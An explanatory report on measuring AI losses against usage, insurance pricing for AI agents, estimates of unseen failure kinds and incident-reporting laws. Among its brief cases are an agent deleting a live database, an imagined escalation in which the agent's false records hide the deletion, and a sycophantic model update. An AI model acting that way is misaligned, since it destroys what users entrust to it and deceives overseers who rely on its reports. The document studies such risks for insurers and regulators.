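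But this is a percentage of people, and the recorded share of the money lost could be much higher. Munich Re finds that a few major events account for most of a year's natural-disaster losses and that records have always included them, so missing small floods makes little difference to the total. If AI losses follow the same pattern, a database could miss most incidents and still record more than a fifth of the money lost. But large AI losses may be easier to hide than floods. Trout and colleagues note that firms have reputational reasons not to disclose failures and that outsiders don't know how often failures occur.

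The scaled record may underestimate today's losses, but we can't be sure because c is unknown. We also can't use it to predict next year's recorded losses, because those will have gaps of their own.

### When even unscaled losses are too high

The simplest exception is a defect that the developer has repaired. In the estimates for self-harm, the assumed share of poor replies fell from 60 per cent in January 2024 to 8 per cent in December 2025. Over the same months, the estimated number of Americans who used a chatbot each week rose from 34 million to 243 million. This gives:

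g × r = (243 ÷ 34) × (8 ÷ 60) = 0.95

Monthly poor replies therefore fell slightly, from about 132,000 to 125,000, even though use had grown sevenfold. This small drop depends on the assumed shares. If the share of poor replies had fallen by only the 52 per cent that clinicians found when they rated ChatGPT's answers, g × r would be 3.4, so monthly poor replies would have more than tripled. But a complete repair makes r zero, so the losses would stay at zero however much use grew.

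Withdrawing a product makes g zero for harms that only that product could cause. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days, can no longer cause losses. Use can also shrink when customers move to a newer model. If an old model handles a tenth of its former traffic, each remaining use would have to do ten times as much harm for past losses to remain a lower bound. The new model may share some of the old one's faults, so an analyst would need to check which ones.

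A one-off event in the base year can have the same effect on the total. Trout and colleagues left OpenAI's bulk removal of shared ChatGPT links out of their index. It would have made up over 80 per cent of the company's own moderation actions in 2024, and it had no equivalent in 2025. If they had included it, the 2025 total would have matched the 2024 total only if all other actions had grown more than fivefold.

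A single rare disaster can distort a record of dollar losses in the same way. Suppose a product's ordinary failures cost $1 million a year, and a $50 million disaster happens once in 50 years on average. The expected loss is $2 million a year ($1 million + $50 million ÷ 50). If g × r × s is 3.8, today's expected loss is $7.6 million a year. But if the disaster happened in the base year, that year's recorded loss is $51 million, nearly seven times today's expected loss.

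The test with g, r and s compares expected losses, whereas a record contains only what happened. Averaging several years reduces the problem, but most AI products have only a few years of history. For some kinds of loss, even a long history isn't enough. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) finds that deaths in past pandemics have such a heavy tail that their average isn't a reliable guide to the future, unlike the average for deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders. Minor robotaxi crashes probably behave like ordinary car accidents, but a fault that spreads through thousands of connected agents might behave more like a pandemic.

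### Total risk and the risk to one user

Total losses can rise while the risk to each user falls, so a lower bound on total losses is not a lower bound on each user's risk. Crashes of self-driving cars rose 1.9-fold between 2024 and 2025, while crashes per mile fell by 42 per cent. On those estimates, a passenger who rode 1,000 miles in each year had about a 0.9 per cent chance of being in a reported incident in 2024 and 0.5 per cent in 2025.

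The answer is different for people who never ride in one. The American population hardly changed between the two years, so the number of these crashes per resident nearly doubled. People can likewise lose money to deepfake fraud without ever using an AI product. Their risk depends on how many fakes reach them, so it may rise if the number of fakes grows faster than the rate of harm per fake falls.

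Mengesha and colleagues add that a full analysis would subtract the harm that AI prevents. If robotaxis replace human drivers who crash more often, total crashes can fall while robotaxi crashes rise. A record of robotaxi crashes is therefore a lower bound on the harm those cars were involved in, but it could be well above the net harm of having them on the road.

For a company or its insurer, the relevant g is the company's own. Trout and colleagues report, from anecdotal evidence, that a firm's AI use tends to jump when the firm moves from a trial to everyday operation. Suppose r × s is 0.2 across an industry. A firm that goes from 100 agent tasks a day to 5,000 has a g of 50, so its expected loss grows tenfold (50 × 0.2). A firm that still runs 100 tasks a day has a g of 1, so its expected loss falls by 80 per cent. Past losses are a lower bound on today's expected loss only for the first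 firm, even if both use the same product.

### Failures that have not happened yet

Scaling past AI losses to present deployment accounts only for the kinds of harm already on record. For example, Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline about C$812 by inventing a refund policy. Multiplying that sum by a growth factor estimates the cost of more invented policies, but not the cost of an agent deleting a company's database, because the chatbot had no means of doing that.

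New kinds of failure help support the unscaled lower bound because they can add to today's total losses but can't reduce them. If systems have begun to fail in new ways since 2023, repairing every fault known then could still leave total losses higher than they were. However, the record does not show how much to add for these new failures.

Statisticians can estimate how often new kinds will appear, using a method that they first applied to counts of animal species. The Good–Turing estimate is:

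chance that the next observation is a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

If a developer watches 1,000 agent sessions and sees 80 kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that a new kind will appear in the next session is about 8 per cent. Seeing many kinds only once suggests that many more remain unseen.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid however often a developer checks it before deciding to stop testing. The researchers tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, using an AI judge to describe the failures and software to group them into 538 kinds. As they drew thousands of sessions at random, the chance of seeing a new kind of failure in the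 next one fell only from about 15 per cent to just under 10. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance was below 10 per cent.

That slow fall partly reflects how finely the software sorted the failures. If about 15 per cent of the sessions contained a failure, there were roughly 750 failures of 538 kinds, so most kinds can only have occurred once or twice. Broader categories would have made fewer failures look new. If every failure counted as a new kind, the chance of finding a new kind would never fall.

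The method also needs sessions that represent the work agents will do after release, or at least differ from it in a known way. A database of news stories doesn't meet that condition. Journalists prefer new kinds of failure, so kinds that appear only once would be overrepresented relative to repeats. If customers start giving agents a new kind of job, a limit calculated from the old jobs no longer applies.

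Even a valid limit on the chance of a new failure doesn't limit its cost. Li and colleagues point out that sampling can't bound the expected cost of unseen failures if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited harm. Suppose an agent has taken a million actions without a disaster. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be up to three per million actions. If the agent can lose at most $10,000 in a disaster, the expected loss is no more than 3 cents per action. If it could lose $10 billion, the limit is $30,000 per action, which is too high to be useful. These limits differ only because of what the agent has permission to do, which an analyst can check without any record of losses.

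Forecasts of rare accidents can be badly wrong even in an industry as heavily studied as nuclear power. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) examined 99 nuclear events that each cost more than $50,000. The losses had a tail index of about 0.7, which means that losses ten times as large were only five times as rare. Engineers, who try to imagine accidents that have not happened when they assess safety, had predicted significantly smaller losses than those that occurred. With a tail index that low, a few more years of data could greatly raise the average loss.

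Geologists' forecasts for Japan had a similar gap. According to *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, earthquake models for the region around Tohoku allowed for a maximum magnitude of 8.2. In 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck, and about 20,000 people died. Deposits from a tsunami in 869 had already suggested that the 8.2 limit might be too low, but modellers were confident in the theory behind it.

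The same paper proposes a way to look for such events before they happen. Analysts start with a real event and ask what could have made its loss slightly worse, perhaps by 10 per cent. They repeat the question until nobody can think of a plausible next step. Applied to the Replit accident, in which an agent deleted a live database and the user later recovered the data, the search might run like this:

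1. The user has no working backup, so the data are gone for good.
2. The database holds the payment records of a large company instead of a small application.
3. The agent's false records hide the deletion for a month, and the company pays the wrong suppliers.
4. The fault comes from a model update, so agents at hundreds of other companies do the same thing that week.

Each step is plausible once the one before it has happened, and the last describes a loss far larger than scaling up the original accident would suggest. But the search doesn't provide a probability for any of the steps. An insurer could use the search to choose how large a loss to prepare for, but would need other evidence to decide how much to add to the expected annual loss.

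## Who holds the exposure data, and how is it used?

The companies that run AI models hold most of the exposure data. They log how many conversations people have and which tools agents call. The businesses that deploy agents have other information, such as whether a delete command reaches a test database or a live one. Insurers hold claims, and regulators receive some incident reports. Because different organisations keep these records, hardly anyone can combine them to calculate the rate of harm per use.

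### How an insurer prices with exposure

An insurer has to set a price before any losses happen, so it needs an estimate of exposure. The formula that Trout and colleagues propose for insuring AI agents starts with an ordinary calculation:

expected loss = severity × probability × usage

Probability here is the harm rate. The insurer then adjusts for the system's safeguards, the client's industry and accumulation risk, and adds a profit margin. Insurers seldom have usage data, so they typically use the client's size or revenue instead, which is a crude proxy because two firms with the same revenue can use AI very differently.

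Suppose a client buys a one-year policy when its agents carry out 100,000 tasks a month. One task in 100,000 causes a loss, and the average loss is $20,000. The expected loss is 20 cents a task, or $240,000 a year at that volume. With a 20 per cent profit margin and no other adjustments, the premium is $300,000 (240,000 ÷ 0.8).

During the year, the client's usage grows fourfold at a steady rate, to 400,000 tasks a month. Its agents complete about 2.6 million tasks instead of 1.2 million, so the expected loss rises to $519,000. If the client's revenue grows by 10 per cent and the insurer adjusts the premium to match, the insurer collects $330,000 and can expect to lose $189,000. Charging 25 cents a task would have brought in $649,000. If usage then stays at 400,000 tasks a month, the next year's expected loss is $960,000, but a premium based on revenue would still be about $330,000.

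An insurer that charges per task assumes that losses grow in proportion to use. If the client's elasticity (β) is 0.5 instead of 1, the year's expected loss is only about $346,000, and the right premium at the same profit margin is about $433,000 (346,000 ÷ 0.8). The revenue-based premium is then about $100,000 too low, and the price per task brings in 1.5 times as much as it should. So an insurer that meters use still has to find out how the harm rate changes as use grows.

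The premium must also cover unusually bad years. Xu and colleagues simulated insurers that charged the expected loss plus a share of the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses. Premiums covered a year's claims and running costs in 24 per cent of simulations when that share was 30 per cent, and in 80 per cent when insurers added the full average, but fewer customers then bought the cover.

### Metering use and testing systems

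Trout and colleagues want insurers to measure AI use directly, much as some car insurers record how their customers drive. Model providers could supply the number of requests or tokens, the model version and how often an agent takes high-impact actions such as payments. Light users would then stop subsidising heavy ones. In cyber insurance, some cloud companies already share data about clients' security settings with insurers.

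They suggest two kinds of test to replace the missing claims history. Performance tests run a client's system on simulated work and count its failures to estimate roughly how likely a failure is. In red teaming, testers attack the system to see how severe a failure could be. Both measure the client's current system, whereas claims data describe older systems and average over many clients. Two firms can use the same model and have very different failure rates because one has better safeguards.

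But rare failures are hard to measure with tests. By the 3/n rule, an insurer would need 300,000 simulated tasks without a failure to show that the failure rate is below the example's one in 100,000. The client could also change its model or instructions the following week. Trout and colleagues suggest repeating the tests often, for instance every quarter. The lead author's employer publishes a standard that requires quarterly tests, so it would benefit if insurers adopted this approach.

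Insurers' clients have reasons to resist having their product's usage metered. Full logs can contain customers' personal data, and even simple counts can show how quickly a product is growing. Detailed records may also become evidence in a lawsuit. Trout and colleagues regard anonymising incident data as a solvable engineering problem, but they cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients conceal damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. Insurers also tend to keep their own data from competitors.

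A client could also manipulate the task count to pay less. At 25 cents a task, a firm that ran 400,000 jobs a month as separate tasks would pay $100,000. If it bundled ten jobs into each task, it would pay $10,000 for the same work and about the same risk. It could also move some work to an open-source model on its own machines, which the provider's meter would not record. An insurer could respond by covering only losses from metered tasks and by counting actions as well as tasks. Tests have a similar weakness, because a developer who knows the questions can prepare the system for them.

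### Borrowing severity from older losses

Because AI agents have no claims history, Xu and colleagues used past losses from cyberattacks and software failures to gauge severity. They collected 31 public cases, a few of which involved AI. The table shows some of the cases.

| Event | Amount |
|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot invents a refund policy | $812 |
| Lawyers cite invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* | $5,000 |
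| Trading software fails at Knight Capital, 2012 | $460 million |
| CrowdStrike's faulty update disrupts Delta Air Lines, 2024 | $500 million |
| Cyberattack on the payment company Change Healthcare, 2024 | $2.3 billion |

These amounts are not strictly comparable because Air Canada's is in Canadian dollars, Delta's is the airline's own disputed figure, and Change Healthcare's is a company projection.

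Xu and colleagues used the cases to check whether their assumed severities were plausible, but not to estimate how often agents cause losses. Severity carries over fairly well from people to agents, because rebuilding a deleted database costs about the same whichever deleted it. Trout and colleagues similarly argue that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so.

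Frequency does not carry over in this way. The number of cyberattacks depends on how many attackers there are and how well companies defend themselves, whereas the number of mistakes agents make depends on how many actions they take and how reliable they are. Records of older losses don't include the number of agent actions. Xu and colleagues also sorted 10,037 incidents from a public security database by type of loss, and 93 per cent involved exposed private data or secrets. An insurer that applied this share to agents would expect mostly leaks, even if its clients' agents were more likely to delete files. The researchers used the database only to check that their method covered the main types of loss.

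The simulated portfolio's probability of failure comes from failure rates in published tests of AI systems. Those rates may be too high for pricing, since an agent's failure at a task, such as fixing a bug, doesn't necessarily cost anyone money.

The severity figures also have gaps, since only one of the 31 cases concerns documents and only two concern finance. Public cases tend to be unusually large, so they are a better guide to how large a loss can be than to the average loss. Xu and colleagues accept that their results can't serve as final insurance rates.

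### Unpriced cover and exclusions

Most insurers do not yet charge separately for AI risk. As of March 2026, more than 90 per cent of their exposure to AI agents was in existing policies that neither mention AI nor price it, according to Trout and colleagues. The industry calls this silent cover. Which policy might pay depends on how a lawyer describes the loss. For example, an invented legal citation may look like professional negligence, and a fake video of an executive may look like crime, according to Leung and colleagues.

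Silent cover hides both the losses and the exposure needed to calculate a harm rate. An insurer that files an AI agent's mistake under professional negligence can't count it as an AI loss. Because the insurer never asked how much the client uses AI, it also has no exposure figure to divide by.

Many insurers are now excluding AI losses. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, filed forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. Trout and colleagues report that several large insurers filed their own exclusions and that American regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such forms.

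Exclusions protect insurers from losses they haven't priced, but they also make claims data less complete. A client whose policy excludes AI has little reason to report an AI loss to its insurer. If AI claims fall over the next few years, exclusions could be the cause even if losses are rising.

A few insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI failures, with limits of up to $50 million. Leung and colleagues found 14 such products or additions to existing policies. They relied on public descriptions, however, and an insurer could still refuse a particular claim. These policies may be the first to produce matching records of AI claims and AI use. Trout and colleagues want regulators to collect the number of such policies, the premiums, and the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Those figures would give claims per policy, but not per conversation or task.

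### What the reporting laws require

Regulators could require companies to report usage alongside incidents. None of the main AI reporting rules does so.

| Rule | Start date | Usage figures required? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | No | No automatic publication |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026, but with little effect until December 2027 | No | No automatic publication |
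| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; voluntary | No | No automatic publication of incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No | Yearly report by a state office |
| OECD common reporting framework | Published February 2025; voluntary | No regular count of uses | Depends on who adopts it |

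Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The number of registered users is one criterion for deciding which models fall under this duty, but developers don't have to send an updated user count with each incident report.

The code of practice gives these developers a way to show that they comply. It sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Reports should describe the harm, the events that led to it and any related near misses, which add to the count of events but leave the denominator unknown.

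Companies and regulators are still working out what belongs in an incident report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a filing that the EU AI Act may not have required. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. When the Commission checks compliance, it can demand further information, which might include usage data, but it must protect any trade secrets it receives. Trout and colleagues expect that only the authorities will see much of the EU's incident data.

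Articles 72 and 73 apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Article 72 requires providers to collect performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. A provider that monitors performance properly would probably know how often its system runs, so Article 72 could eventually produce good exposure data, though only in the provider's own files.

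Santoro expected the EU's incident reporting rules to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has since delayed most of its rules for high-risk systems. Articles 72 and 73 still apply from 2 August 2026, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. However, the rules that define a high-risk system now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Until those rules apply, the two articles probably bind hardly anyone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

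California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each report must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The requirement covers only extreme events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, so it would not have applied to Air Canada's refund error or Replit's deleted database.

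New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it was not yet in force in December 2026. The OECD's non-binding framework offers governments and companies 29 criteria for describing incidents consistently, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. An incident report can at most record how widely a system was in use at the time, so even a complete set of reports would not show how use changed from year to year.

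### What a useful disclosure would contain

To restate past losses, analysts need regular counts of use, including for periods when nothing went wrong. A model provider could publish the number of conversations and agent tasks each quarter, broken down by type of use and by what the agent had permission to do. The table shows an example for an invented company.

| Type of use | First quarter | Fourth quarter | Growth factor |
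|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 900 million | 1,080 million | 1.2 |
| Agent tasks with permission only to read | 40 million | 80 million | 2 |
| Agent tasks with permission to change or delete files | 5 million | 30 million | 6 |
| Agent tasks with permission to move money | 0.2 million | 2 million | 10 |
| Total | 945.2 million | 1,192 million | 1.3 |

An analyst restating the first quarter's losses from deleted files at present scale would multiply them by 6. The growth factor based on the company's total would be only 1.3, because ordinary conversations make up most of that total. Conversations could be divided further, for example into medical, legal and financial advice. It would also help to know how many tasks needed human approval before taking effect.

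The definitions need to stay the same from year to year. If a company has to change one, it could publish one quarter's figures under both the old and the new definition. If the old definition gives 10 million tasks and the new one gives 12 million, analysts could multiply earlier figures by 1.2 to make them roughly comparable.

Two companies may also count the same task. When an airline's agent runs on another company's model, the model provider can count requests, but the airline knows which ones led to refunds. Each disclosure should therefore state whether it covers a company's own products, other businesses' use of its models, or both.

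The EU's Digital Services Act already sets a legal precedent for publishing exposure data. It requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months, though this measures exposure only by number of users.

The burden of reporting is a reasonable objection. Providers already count requests for billing, but sorting them by type of use takes extra work, and a small firm may not know every permission its agents have. Reviewers of the report by Trout and colleagues warned that AI is used in so many industries that detailed reporting could overburden firms, especially those that build on other companies' models. A regulator could start with the few largest providers, which handle most of the traffic, and accept estimates from random samples. If 2 per cent of a random sample of 10,000 tasks involved payments, the true share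 would probably be between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent, which is accurate enough for a growth factor.

Confidentiality is harder to deal with. Detailed counts would show competitors which products are growing, and the count for a category with only one large customer could reveal that customer's business. Software also has to read conversations to classify them, even if the company publishes only totals. Trout and colleagues point to aviation, where industry-wide programmes collect safety reports while protecting submitters' privacy.

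Companies could also publish an index instead of raw counts. If the index for payment tasks rises from 100 to 1,000, analysts can calculate a growth factor of 10 without learning how many tasks there were. But they couldn't calculate a harm rate from the index, so a regulator or another trusted body would still need the raw counts.
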